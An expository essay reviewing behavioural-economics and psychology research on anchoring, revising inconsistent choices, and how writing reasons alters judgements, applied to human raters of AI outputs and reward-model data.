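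Another experiment found a similar pattern with ordinary products. Fifty-five business students first said whether they would buy each of several items at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number. The most they would then pay for a cordless keyboard averaged $56 among students with digits in the top fifth and $16 among those in the bottom fifth. More than 95% of students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, even though they had little idea what either was worth.

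Ariely and colleagues think the first decision becomes a precedent. To test this, they played people three different noises and suggested a payment for each, either 10¢, 50¢ and 90¢ in that order or the reverse. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three figures. People who had started at 10¢ and just seen 90¢ asked for 45¢ on average, while those who had started at 90¢ and just seen 10¢ asked for 63¢. This suggests that the first figure affected their answers more than the latest one.

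An automatic consistency check did not remove the effect. In one experiment, a computer followed every price by asking whether the person would accept 5¢ less or 5¢ more, and pointed out any contradiction. People who had first considered 50¢ still asked for about 60¢ on average, against 40¢ for those who had first considered 10¢, and the two groups showed no sign of converging over nine rounds. Such a check only catches answers that contradict each other, so it can't detect that a person's prices are all arbitrarily high or low.

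Seeing other people's bids did not help either. When students bid against each other in groups of six to eight, with all bids shown on a board, the bids within each group converged, but around that group's own starting point. Raters who discuss hard cases in a shared chat could likewise converge on whichever verdict came first.

This makes transitivity, one of the usual tests of a real preference, less informative. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembered every past choice and accepted transitivity would never violate it, so passing the test may show only that a rater remembers their earlier answers.

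### What survived replication

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the first step, in which an irrelevant number changes the price people give. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) used an obviously random price and found no effect in a large sample of people selling a bottle of wine.

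Maniadis, Tufano and List reran one of the noise experiments and found a statistically insignificant effect about half the size of the original. They called this a failure to replicate. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that the new data were too imprecise to distinguish a sizable effect from no effect. Nearly half of the prices were 10¢ or less, which left little room for a low number to pull them down. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the replication was inconclusive.

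*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found a moderate anchoring effect overall, smaller than the early experiments had suggested. The effect was weaker when people were selling and stronger when the number was not random. This helps explain the null result with wine. The findings are less reassuring for rating, because a score in a guideline's worked example does not look random.

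There is also some doubt about Ariely's data in general. Retraction Watch, in *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, reports that in September 2026 a journal retracted a 2002 paper he co-wrote, after analysts found evidence of data tampering. It was his second retraction, and two more of his papers are under expressions of concern. The 2003 paper is not among these four, but independent results deserve more weight than its striking figures.

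Those independent results are better evidence on whether a first answer can be swayed than on whether it shapes later ones. Li and colleagues deliberately counted only the first number each person saw. Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, found that a random number's influence on what people would pay faded over time but did not disappear completely. Falk and Zimmermann provide better evidence that early answers carry forward, because their students stuck to their own earlier answers with no irrelevant number involved.

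### Memory also stops a scale from drifting

A rater with no memory of her earlier scores would have a different problem, because her standards could drift. Suppose she scores 200 answers in an afternoon and becomes stricter by one point every ten answers. By the end, an answer that would have earned 60 at lunchtime gets 40. A constant bias would cancel out when her scores are compared, but this drift makes an early answer beat an equally good late one. She avoids it if she remembers what a 60 looked like, and a fixed standard is better than a moving one even if she chose it arbitrarily.

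In the noise experiments, people's answers showed something like drift. When they priced the same noises a second time, they asked for less than in the first round, whatever figure they had started from, perhaps because they were learning how low the computer's offers tended to be. Among the students who counted letters with no prize to win, the more consistent ones were also more accurate, so consistency can be a sign of accuracy when nobody has asked for it.

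A developer can test for the two problems separately. Repeating an answer early and late in a session shows whether a rater's standard has moved. Giving raters different starting items shows whether those items affect all the later scores. Both rows of the table of five scores would pass the repeat test, because a rater who fits every score to her first would give C the same mark again. Only comparing the rows would reveal the problem. Keeping a reference answer with a fixed score on the screen would help with both problems, but the developer would then be choosing the overall level of the scores.

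### What this implies for raters of AI outputs

None of these experiments told people who were rating AI outputs to be consistent. The closest is the letter-counting experiment, which used a prize rather than an instruction to make people want to look consistent. Its results make it likely that such an instruction would increase consistency, but they also show that this kind of increase isn't evidence of greater accuracy. They don't show how large the effect would be.

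The effect could well be smaller when people rate answers. Someone who compares two answers to a new prompt each time has few earlier judgments to match, and carried-over values seem to affect only a narrow range of judgments. In the noise experiment with 90 students, the starting number changed the price people asked but not how they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus. However, raters whose jobs depend on quality checks have more reason to look consistent than students competing for €10.

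A direct test would give the instruction to a random half of the raters, shuffle the starting items in both halves, repeat some items late in the session and include some with answers that can be checked. Answers to repeated items should match more often whether the instruction only removes noise or carries early answers forward. If it only removes noise, accuracy should also rise, and the starting items should affect later answers no more than they do without the instruction. If it carries early answers forward, the starting items should have a larger effect.

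## Showing people their contradictions and letting them revise

People who try to be consistent from memory can fix only the contradictions they notice. Since the 1960s, decision researchers have shown people their contradictions and asked what they want to do about them.

A person first makes an ordinary set of choices. The researchers look for choices that conflict with a general rule, such as transitivity, and show them to her together. She can then change her choices, reject the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

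Suppose a rater prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she is shown this cycle and says she misread C, the cycle looks like a slip. If she says she meant all three choices, because each pair raised a different issue, and that she sees no reason why they should form a ranking, the cycle looks like a real preference. If she changes nothing but doesn't reject the rule that preferences should form a ranking, it is hard to tell which it is, because she may be tired or may not have followed the explanation.

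Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once she understood the rule and what her choices implied. They give more weight to the second set of choices because people know strictly more when they make them. This is a fair point about information, but people have also learned that someone is checking their choices.

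### Arguments for and against a rule

The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that when he reversed one of his own preferences, he had "corrected an error". He was defending the sure-thing principle, which holds that if two options pay the same in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais had devised a pair of choices in which many people break it:

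- $1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. The conflict is easier to see if each choice is treated as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option you take. The other 11 offer the same alternatives in both choices, either $1 million on every ticket or $5 million on ten tickets and nothing on one. By Savage's principle, anyone who takes the certain million in the first choice should take the chance of $1 million in the second. The case for breaking the principle is that certainty is worth something in itself, and only the first choice offers it.

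In 1974, Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments on both sides and let them choose again. The violations persisted. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the study had only 29 people making hypothetical choices, but Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the result with real payments and many more people. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that, in both the original study and the replication, the violations became systematic only after people had read the arguments, so some people may have acquired their taste for certainty during the experiment.

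### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any lotteries. For each rule, a subject could either let the experimenters apply it for her or make the choice herself. If she adopted transitivity and then picked A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for her. Because she might be paid according to the result, she had a reason to adopt only rules she agreed with.

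The list contained six standard axioms and six "control axioms" that reversed them, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Students adopted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 10% of the time. But adopting an axiom didn't help them follow it. In the relevant choices, they broke axioms they had adopted 30% of the time and axioms they hadn't adopted 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

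The students then saw each conflict on a separate screen. Under one rule, removing an option you didn't pick should not change your choice. A student would break this rule by picking a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, then switching to the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 option was removed. The screen showed both choices beside the rule, with an explanation of what she would have received under it. She could change either choice, drop the rule or do nothing.

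| What students did about a conflict | Standard axioms (468 conflicts) | Control axioms (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the standard axioms are often mistakes. But the 20% in the right-hand column changed a choice to fit a backwards rule, probably out of confusion, a habit of following rules or a wish to please the experimenters. Some of the 47% presumably changed theirs for the same reasons, rather than to correct a mistake.

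A larger online study, with 500 people, makes this more worrying. It tested only independence, an axiom closely related to Savage's principle, and its reversed version. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with the real axiom and the same share of conflicts with the reversed one. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people revised mainly because they were thinking more carefully, we would expect the higher scorers to be the ones who favored independence.

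One participant wrote that the choices that had broken the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and reported switching them all to match the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people may use axioms to help with difficult decisions. For those people, the rule settled an unclear preference rather than correcting a slip.

### Showing two versions of the same choice

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used concrete choices rather than abstract rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary investment plans, each of which determined how much they could spend every year in retirement. The same plans appeared in different forms. One screen might show two 50–50 gambles in a row, and another the final outcomes, each with an overall chance of 25%. Someone who cares only about the outcomes and their chances should choose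 the same plan on both screens. In one such comparison, students chose the same plan 25% of the time on the first screen and 43% of the time on the second.

When a student's choices differed, the computer displayed both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify this. A student who thought the choices should match could then choose either plan for both situations, keep her original choices after all, or reverse both. For comparison, the computer asked the same question about some pairs of choices that already matched.

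Of these students, 237 returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised 46% of the conflicting pairs but only 2% of the matching ones, so the question alone did not make people change their answers. The comparison doesn't rule out a wish to please the researchers, because the matching pairs contained no contradiction to fix.

By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circular preferences had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%. The drop in circular preferences is partly automatic, because the computer responded to cycles by inviting students to rank the options, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. Before making any choices, more than half of the students had said they could imagine having circular preferences themselves.

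There is also more than one way to remove a contradiction. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can reverse any one of the three verdicts:

| Verdict reversed | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Three raters could start with the same cycle of preferences, each revise their answers to make them transitive, and end up with three different favourites.

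Benjamin and colleagues checked whether students revised towards the same preferences in both sessions. Students' initial choices matched across the sessions 68% of the time, and their revised choices matched 72% of the time. Most students saw different sums of money the second time, but even among those who saw the same sums, the match rate rose only from about 73% to 78%. This is evidence that revision brings out some lasting preferences, but the gain is small compared with the fall in contradictions. The average number of cycles per student also fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session, but was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second.

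Students who revised a conflicting pair picked a reason from a list. The most common, at 46%, was "I made a mistake when I first chose." Another 38% picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axioms, but the second reason describes a preference that the procedure changed or helped to form, rather than an error that it removed. Among students who let a conflict stand, 57% said that the two situations were different enough to warrant different choices.

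One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students' investment choice at age 50 depended on whether they had earlier turned down a safe plan. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end, so these students may really have cared about what they had given up.

### Which rules people return to

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall figures, a student who broke many axioms counts many times, and an axiom tested by many questions counts more than one tested by few. Dominance, the rule against choosing a plainly worse lottery, accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time and counted each person once per axiom.

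The original percentages already show how much the axioms differ:

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed choices to fit it | Changed choices to fit its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option you didn't pick leaves your choice the same | 78% of 63 conflicts | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
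| Consistency | You choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing it in both leaves your choice the same | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery leaves your choice the same | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | You take the lottery with the better chances of winning more | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

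Bayle and colleagues found that people favoured the standard version overall, but individually only transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives showed a clear difference, and the other four showed no reliable difference. The evidence on consistency and branch independence is weak because so few people had adopted the reversed rule and then broken it. The lack of a difference for independence is more convincing because the online study had hundreds of conflicts and also found no difference.

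Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 people in the United States. Those who had adopted the axiom and broken it revised their choices to follow it 21% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule, so the effect is real but much smaller than in the laboratory. 51% of people had adopted the reversed rule, compared with 78% for the standard one, which suggests many were confused or not paying attention.

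Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons why people revise their choices to follow some rules but not others. Independence, branch independence and dominance all involve combining lotteries, so people may not see that they have broken these rules even after an explanation. People who break independence may also reject it, as Slovic and Tversky's subjects seemed to. Failing to understand a rule is very different from rejecting it, but people leave their choices unrevised in both cases.

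### Breaking a rule on purpose

Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people at the University of Bonn using lotteries that offer a reason to break the rules. In this example, the computer draws a number from 1 to 100:

| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 also offers a 42% chance of €9, and Lottery 2 a 38% chance of €9. Otherwise they pay nothing. Lottery 1 is therefore better by the dominance rule, and is worth €9.78 on average against €9.42. But if someone picks Lottery 1 and the computer draws 90, she gets nothing and knows she could have had €30 from Lottery 2. If she picks Lottery 2, the most she can miss out on is €21.

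Suppose she minds large misses much more than small ones, and her regret in euros is the square of the missed amount divided by 100. Missing out on €30 then feels like losing €9, while missing out on €9 feels like losing 81 cents. Her average regret is €1.95 with Lottery 1 and €1.22 with Lottery 2. After subtracting it, she values Lottery 1 at €7.83 and Lottery 2 at €8.20, so she can fully understand the dominance rule and still choose to break it. In an earlier experiment with the same odds and smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the second lottery.

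Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if, by the end, the person had adopted the rule and followed it, and intentional if she had not adopted the rule and still broke it. They classified 948 cases across four rules. In 59%, the person never broke the rule. Another 25% were clearly either mistakes or intentional violations, and about 70% of these were intentional. The intentional share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity and 91% for branch independence.

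The figure for transitivity is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which people usually changed their choices to fit that rule. Herweg and colleagues altered several parts of the design and tested the effect of two of the changes.

They left out the control axioms, because seeing absurd rules might make the standard ones look better. Their subjects chose to adopt a rule only 61% of the time, compared with about 85% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. But without control axioms, they couldn't measure how readily people would adopt a rule regardless of its content.

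Herweg and colleagues also let everyone revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck had offered this only to people who adopted a rule and then broke it, so their revision figures left out anyone who disliked the rule from the start and broke it deliberately. Much of the dispute is about whether to count these people. When Herweg and colleagues excluded them from their own data, the intentional share of clear violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity.

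When everyone is included, a person who declines a rule, breaks it and then clicks through the revision screens without changing anything counts as an intentional violator. A violation counts as a mistake only if the person makes the effort to correct it. In about 71% of the intentional cases, people had not changed their minds about adopting the rule. Some may have rejected it, but others may have wanted to make their own choices or expected to follow the rule without help. The 70% figure therefore probably overstates how often people break rules on purpose, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's design probably understates it.

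Herweg and colleagues also used more neutral wording. They called each axiom a "choice assistant" rather than a "decision rule", and reminded people of their own choices and the assistant's without calling the choices inconsistent. People saw all their choices related to an axiom together, so they could treat a repeated pattern as an argument against the axiom. Herweg and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

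They tested whether it mattered that people could see a reason to break the rule. The layout in the example shows what someone would miss with each number. Another 112 people saw only a list of each lottery's prizes and chances, which hides this information. Nobody broke the dominance rule in this format, since one list was plainly better. But for the other three rules, most of the clear violations were still intentional, including 83% of those for transitivity, so seeing what they would miss can't be the main reason people stood by those choices.

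If a developer shows raters their contradictions but gives them no way to reject the consistency rule, a rater who meant all her verdicts still has to change one. The developer then has no record that she disagreed with the rule.

### Letting people discard an answer

Health economists use a gentler procedure in surveys for the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire about quality of life. The questionnaire describes health on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, each with five levels of severity. Researchers ask the public how good or bad different combinations of these levels would be, and use the answers to compare the benefits of medical treatments.

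In one common method, people say how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in a given state of health. If someone says seven, the state gets a value of 0.7. Death has a value of 0, and states that people consider worse than death can have values as low as −1. People usually value ten states one after another, and they sometimes give one state a higher value than another even though the first is worse in at least one respect and better in none.

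The EuroQol Group, which runs the EQ-5D, added a feedback module to catch contradictory answers. After the tenth state, the computer shows people the ranking their answers imply and lets them flag any state that seems out of place. They cannot give a flagged state a new value. Researchers leave that answer out, so people don't have to make up a value that fits the ranking.

*Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L* (Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner, 2017) tried the module with 100 people in Germany. Forty of them flagged at least one answer. The share of people with inconsistent answers fell from 13% to 6%, and the share of answers that were inconsistent fell from 1.4% to 0.7%. Average values did not change significantly, though a small shift could easily go unnoticed in a sample of this size.

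The pattern was the same in larger trials. Wong, Shah and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module* that the share of people with inconsistent answers fell from 17.8% to 10.6% in the Netherlands and from 31.8% to 22.3% in Hong Kong, with about 400 people in each place.

Removing answers can never create a contradiction between those that remain, so some improvement was inevitable. The Germans flagged 67 of their 1,000 answers, although only about 14 had been inconsistent, and this removed only about seven inconsistencies. Most of the flagged answers therefore probably broke no logical rule. People seem to have looked at the ranking and disagreed with it, and an automatic check for contradictions would have missed such disagreements. Most of those who commented afterwards liked being able to review their answers, and one explained that it had been impossible to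 remember them all during the task.

The module's effect still depends on who uses it. German interviewers found that some people needed strong encouragement to look at their answers again. In a survey of 1,014 people in Hong Kong, *Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module* (Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2017) found that people who removed answers differed in background from those who did not. The researchers suggest that thinking skills could either raise or lower the number of removals, because people who understand the task well may have fewer answers to correct but may also be better at spotting them. They left the flagged answers out of Hong Kong's official values because they saw no point in keeping answers that people had rejected.

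## How giving reasons changes a judgement

The people in the EQ-5D surveys reviewed answers they had already given, whereas developers often ask raters to write a reason for each verdict before or while they decide. Experiments with jams, posters and faces suggest that giving reasons can change the preference itself, at least for a while.

### From a feeling to a reason and back

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) imagine someone who looks at a Monet and likes it. When she tries to explain why, it occurs to her that some of the colours are not very pleasing and that a haystack is a rather boring subject. Neither thought explains her reaction, but both are easy to put into words and sound like plausible reasons to judge a painting good or bad. She may then decide that she doesn't much like the painting.

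On this account, people have limited access to the causes of their reactions. They come up with plausible causes that are easy to put into words, then adjust their attitude to fit. The attitude stays the same if those causes agree with the original feeling. Someone who likes the Monet and thinks of its nice colours will go on liking it, even if the colours weren't why they liked it.

Analysing a preference could disturb it in two other ways. People might give an attribute more weight on one item than on the next, or they might find something good and bad in everything and score all the options about the same. Suppose a rater reads two replies to someone whose dog has died, one warm but rambling and the other well organised but cold. She scores both out of 100 on Monday and again on Friday.

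| Effect of giving reasons | Monday: warm, organised | Friday: warm, organised |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 80, 60 | 80, 60 |
| Her attitude shifts towards what is easy to say | 60, 80 | 60, 80 |
| She weighs the attributes less steadily | 85, 55 | 60, 75 |
| She scores the replies closer together | 71, 69 | 71, 69 |

The shift in attitude is the hardest to catch, because the rater gives the same scores each time. A reward model trained on those scores would learn to prefer cold, organised replies. Unsteady weighting would show up as soon as the rater scored the same replies again. Scores of 71 and 69 preserve the original order, but small slips in weighting would often reverse it, and the reward model would learn that the two replies are almost equally good.

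### Jams and courses

In the best-known experiment, described in *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 college students to taste and rate five strawberry jams, which trained experts had judged to range widely in quality. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. These details come from the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which draws on a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

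The ratings of students who hadn't explained themselves had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who had given reasons. For example, if the jams are numbered from 1, the experts' favourite, to 5, a student who ranked them 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 would have a correlation of 0.6 with the experts, and one who ranked them 3, 2, 5, 1, 4 would have a correlation of 0.1.

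In Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, some evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of analysis led to choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons drew students' attention to the wrong criteria, whereas evaluating every attribute made their judgements more moderate, so they distinguished less between courses. Evaluating every attribute is closer to scoring against a rubric than to writing a reason.

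Agreement with experts is an odd standard for taste. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that if experts prefer one brand of jam and we prefer another, there is no harm as long as we are happy with ours. (The "experts" on courses were other students, so those evaluations at least came from the same sort of people.) Whether the standard is fair for raters depends on their role. If they are standing in for a developer's experts, which Coyne calls extension, a fall in agreement from 0.55 to 0.11 would be a serious problem. If the developer wants to know what the raters themselves like, the fall shows that the writing task changed their answers, but not that it made them worse.

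### A poster to take home

A better test is whether people are later happy with what they chose. Wilson and colleagues showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw away the written reasons, and the students rated the posters anonymously from 1 to 9. With nobody watching, each student then picked one poster to keep.

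Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. The students who gave reasons listed about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although the other group rated those posters only about 4 out of 9. Their ratings then closely followed their reasons. The researchers correlated each student's ratings with the attitudes her reasons implied, and the average correlation was 0.93.

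About 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of the students by phone. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than the others, although both groups had liked their chosen posters equally on the day of the experiment. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons faded from memory and the students' usual way of judging pictures returned.

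If so, the writing task led some students to construct a preference that did not last. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had hoped that people could build a value deliberately and then stand by it, but writing half a page of reasons about each poster was evidently not enough.

The explanation implies that regret should be concentrated among students whose reasons led them to a humorous poster. The six of them who answered the phone were the least satisfied. But the 14 who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied, on average, than students in the other group who took one, which fits the explanation less well. The numbers are too small to show whether this difference was due to chance.

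Wilson and colleagues also checked whether giving reasons had brought ratings closer together. The gap between each student's highest and lowest rating was not reliably smaller, nor had it been smaller among the students who gave reasons about jam. So far, only the students who evaluated every attribute of every course have shown a smaller gap.

### What the critics say

Newell and Shanks think the jam study has acquired "folkloric status" and that people have read far too much into it. The students' ratings of the jams matched their stated reasons very closely, and Newell and Shanks suggest that the students may have lined the two up because they expected someone to check. The result would then reflect a wish to look consistent, as with the students who competed for €10 by giving matching estimates, rather than poor self-knowledge. The poster experiment makes this explanation less likely,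 because participants saw the experimenter throw their reasons away, though people may also want to be consistent in their own eyes. The practical result for a developer is similar under both explanations, because the rating moves towards whatever the rater has written.

Memory may also have affected the students' rankings, according to the MIT Press Reader. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have relied on whatever was easiest to remember. In an early version of the experiment, five students explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it, and their rankings were closer to the experts'. Five students are too few to prove much, but if memory caused much of the harm to the students' judgement, giving reasons should harm a rater's judgement less, because she usually has both answers in front of her as she writes.

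All the samples were small. With the test that Wilson and colleagues used, the difference in poster choices would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if one of the eight students who gave reasons and took a humorous poster had taken a painting instead. No large, direct replication of the jam study seems to have appeared. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, studied course choice again with a modified procedure. According to Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, that work shows that deliberation can distract people from the most relevant information.

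Some well-known failed replications concern a different claim, that people choose better after being distracted than after thinking. In one early study, 60% of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% after deliberating. A later experiment with almost 400 people varied the distraction, the time allowed and the difficulty of the choice, and about 60% chose the best option regardless. This result counts against the idea that unconscious thought is superior, but it has little bearing on the jam and poster studies, where people wrote down reasons for their own tastes.

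Psychologists also disagree about how much of our thinking is unconscious. Newell and Shanks (2014) criticised the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions in general. Dijksterhuis, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2014) accused them of sampling the literature selectively. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted their criticism of how researchers measure awareness but thought they had understated the evidence. The claim that people can't identify what causes their preferences is therefore less certain than the finding that their ratings follow their reasons.

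### Thinking harder and rating less steadily

In *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996) tested whether thinking about reasons makes people's criteria less stable. They showed people 64 cartoon faces that varied in six features, such as a straight or crooked nose. A second experiment used 60 photographs from a college yearbook. Half the participants thought about why they liked each face before rating it. The researchers then treated each person's ratings as a weighted sum of the six features and estimated the weights.

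People who had thought about their reasons weighted facial features less consistently from one set of faces to the next. For example, a straight nose might add ten points to someone's rating of faces in one set and take five off her rating of faces in the next.

People can apply poor criteria consistently. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis give the example of someone who judges flats only by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen. This is a silly way to choose a home, but she will reach the same verdict every time if she counts correctly. The researchers therefore measured the consistency of the final ratings directly. People rated a set of items, then rated them again 40 to 50 minutes later on an unmarked line with a range of 50 points. Some had to think hard and find clear reasons for each rating, while others had to go by their first impression.

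| Items | People | Average change after deliberating | Average change after first impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Jelly bean flavours | 60 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Flats described by nine attributes | 90 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Flats described by three attributes | the same 90 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

Another group in the jelly bean experiment got no instructions about how to decide, and their ratings changed by 3.4 points, about as much as those of people going by first impressions. This suggests that deliberating made ratings less steady, rather than that first impressions made them steadier. Deliberating did not make ratings more accurate either. Half the paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston, and people who deliberated were no better at preferring those from the Museum of Modern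 Art.

A fifth experiment used Chinese characters again, and this time all 93 participants deliberated. Those who had to consider five attributes, such as symmetry and balance, changed their ratings by 7.3 points on average, and those who could think about whatever they liked changed theirs by 6.8. Those told to judge attractiveness by symmetry alone changed theirs the least, by 5.6 points, because they were answering a narrower question.

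These results deserve some caution. The p-values for the main comparisons lay between 0.03 and 0.06, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. An experiment with a true effect just large enough to reach that threshold on average would reach it only about half the time, so five such experiments would all reach it about 3% of the time. The real effect may well be smaller than it looks. Deliberating also took much less time than writing a paragraph would. People who deliberated spent 4.6 seconds on each character in the first session, compared with 2.4 seconds for those going by first impressions.

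The experiments on steadiness are compatible with the poster study, where ratings closely followed reasons, if different reasons come to mind on different occasions. A rater who thinks up her own reasons might mention tone today and length tomorrow, and her ratings would vary as a result. If a form required her to comment on length every time, her ratings would be steadier, whether or not she cares about length. Damian (2012) offers some support for this, finding that conscious thought involved more use of rules than unconscious thought did, but no less intuition.

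### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Students in the poster experiment wrote their reasons for themselves, but raters usually write theirs for someone else, who may reject their work. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied what people choose when they might have to defend their choice. He had 372 students choose between products. He promised some confidentiality and told the others that their classmates would evaluate their choices by name and might ask for a justification.

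One choice was between a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 six-pack rated 75. Neither is plainly better. Some students also saw a third beer, rated 75 but costing $3.10. They had no obvious reason to buy it, but it gave them a reason to choose the $2.80 beer, which had the same rating and cost less. For other students, the third beer was rated 65 and cost $2.20, which gave them the same reason to choose the $1.90 beer. The table shows the share of students who chose the $2.80 beer.

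| | Third beer favours the $1.90 beer | Third beer favours the $2.80 beer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential choice | 57% | 67% |
| Students might have to justify it | 53% | 87% |

Adding an irrelevant beer to the options shifted choices by 10 percentage points in private and by 34 among students who might have to explain their choice. Simonson thinks comparing it with the others appeals to people who don't know their audience's tastes, because nobody can dispute that one beer is better value than another of the same quality.

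He summarised the beer and car choices with the formula that reward models use, extended to more than two options. An option's value rose by 1.17 if it was clearly better than another on the list, and by a further 0.44 if people expected to justify their choice. Between two otherwise equally good options, people would choose the one with this advantage 76% of the time in private and 83% of the time when they expected to justify the choice. A standard reward model can't represent this, because the score it gives each answer doesn't depend on what else the rater saw. DeepMind's raters, who picked the best of several replies, may have faced the same situation whenever one reply was a slightly worse version of another.

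In a smaller study, Simonson asked graduate students to think aloud as they chose. One student had earlier rated the importance of a supermarket's distance as 10 out of 10 and its variety as only 4. The student first chose the nearest supermarket, then noticed that the one with the most variety was both closer and more varied than a third, and switched to it. That comparison gave no information about whether the extra variety was worth the longer journey.

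People may also want to avoid blame, which is different from wanting a good argument. Products were 17.5 percentage points more popular, on average, when they were the middle option in a range. In another study, 100 students predicted that a class would be less likely to criticise a middle option, but not that it would be easier to justify. The students described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy" as well as safe. In the main experiment, expecting to justify a choice made middle options only 2.6 points more popular, which could be due to chance. A pilot with 147 students had found a clear increase.

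### When an audience helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on people who expect to answer to others for their judgements. This accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes makes it worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. To help, accountability must start before people decide, and they must respect their audience, not know its views and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

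The reasoning behind these conditions is that people prefer to save effort. If they know what the audience thinks, they can simply agree. If they have already committed to a position, they can put their effort into defending it. But if they haven't decided and don't know the audience's views, they have to anticipate objections from several sides, and may discover a good one.

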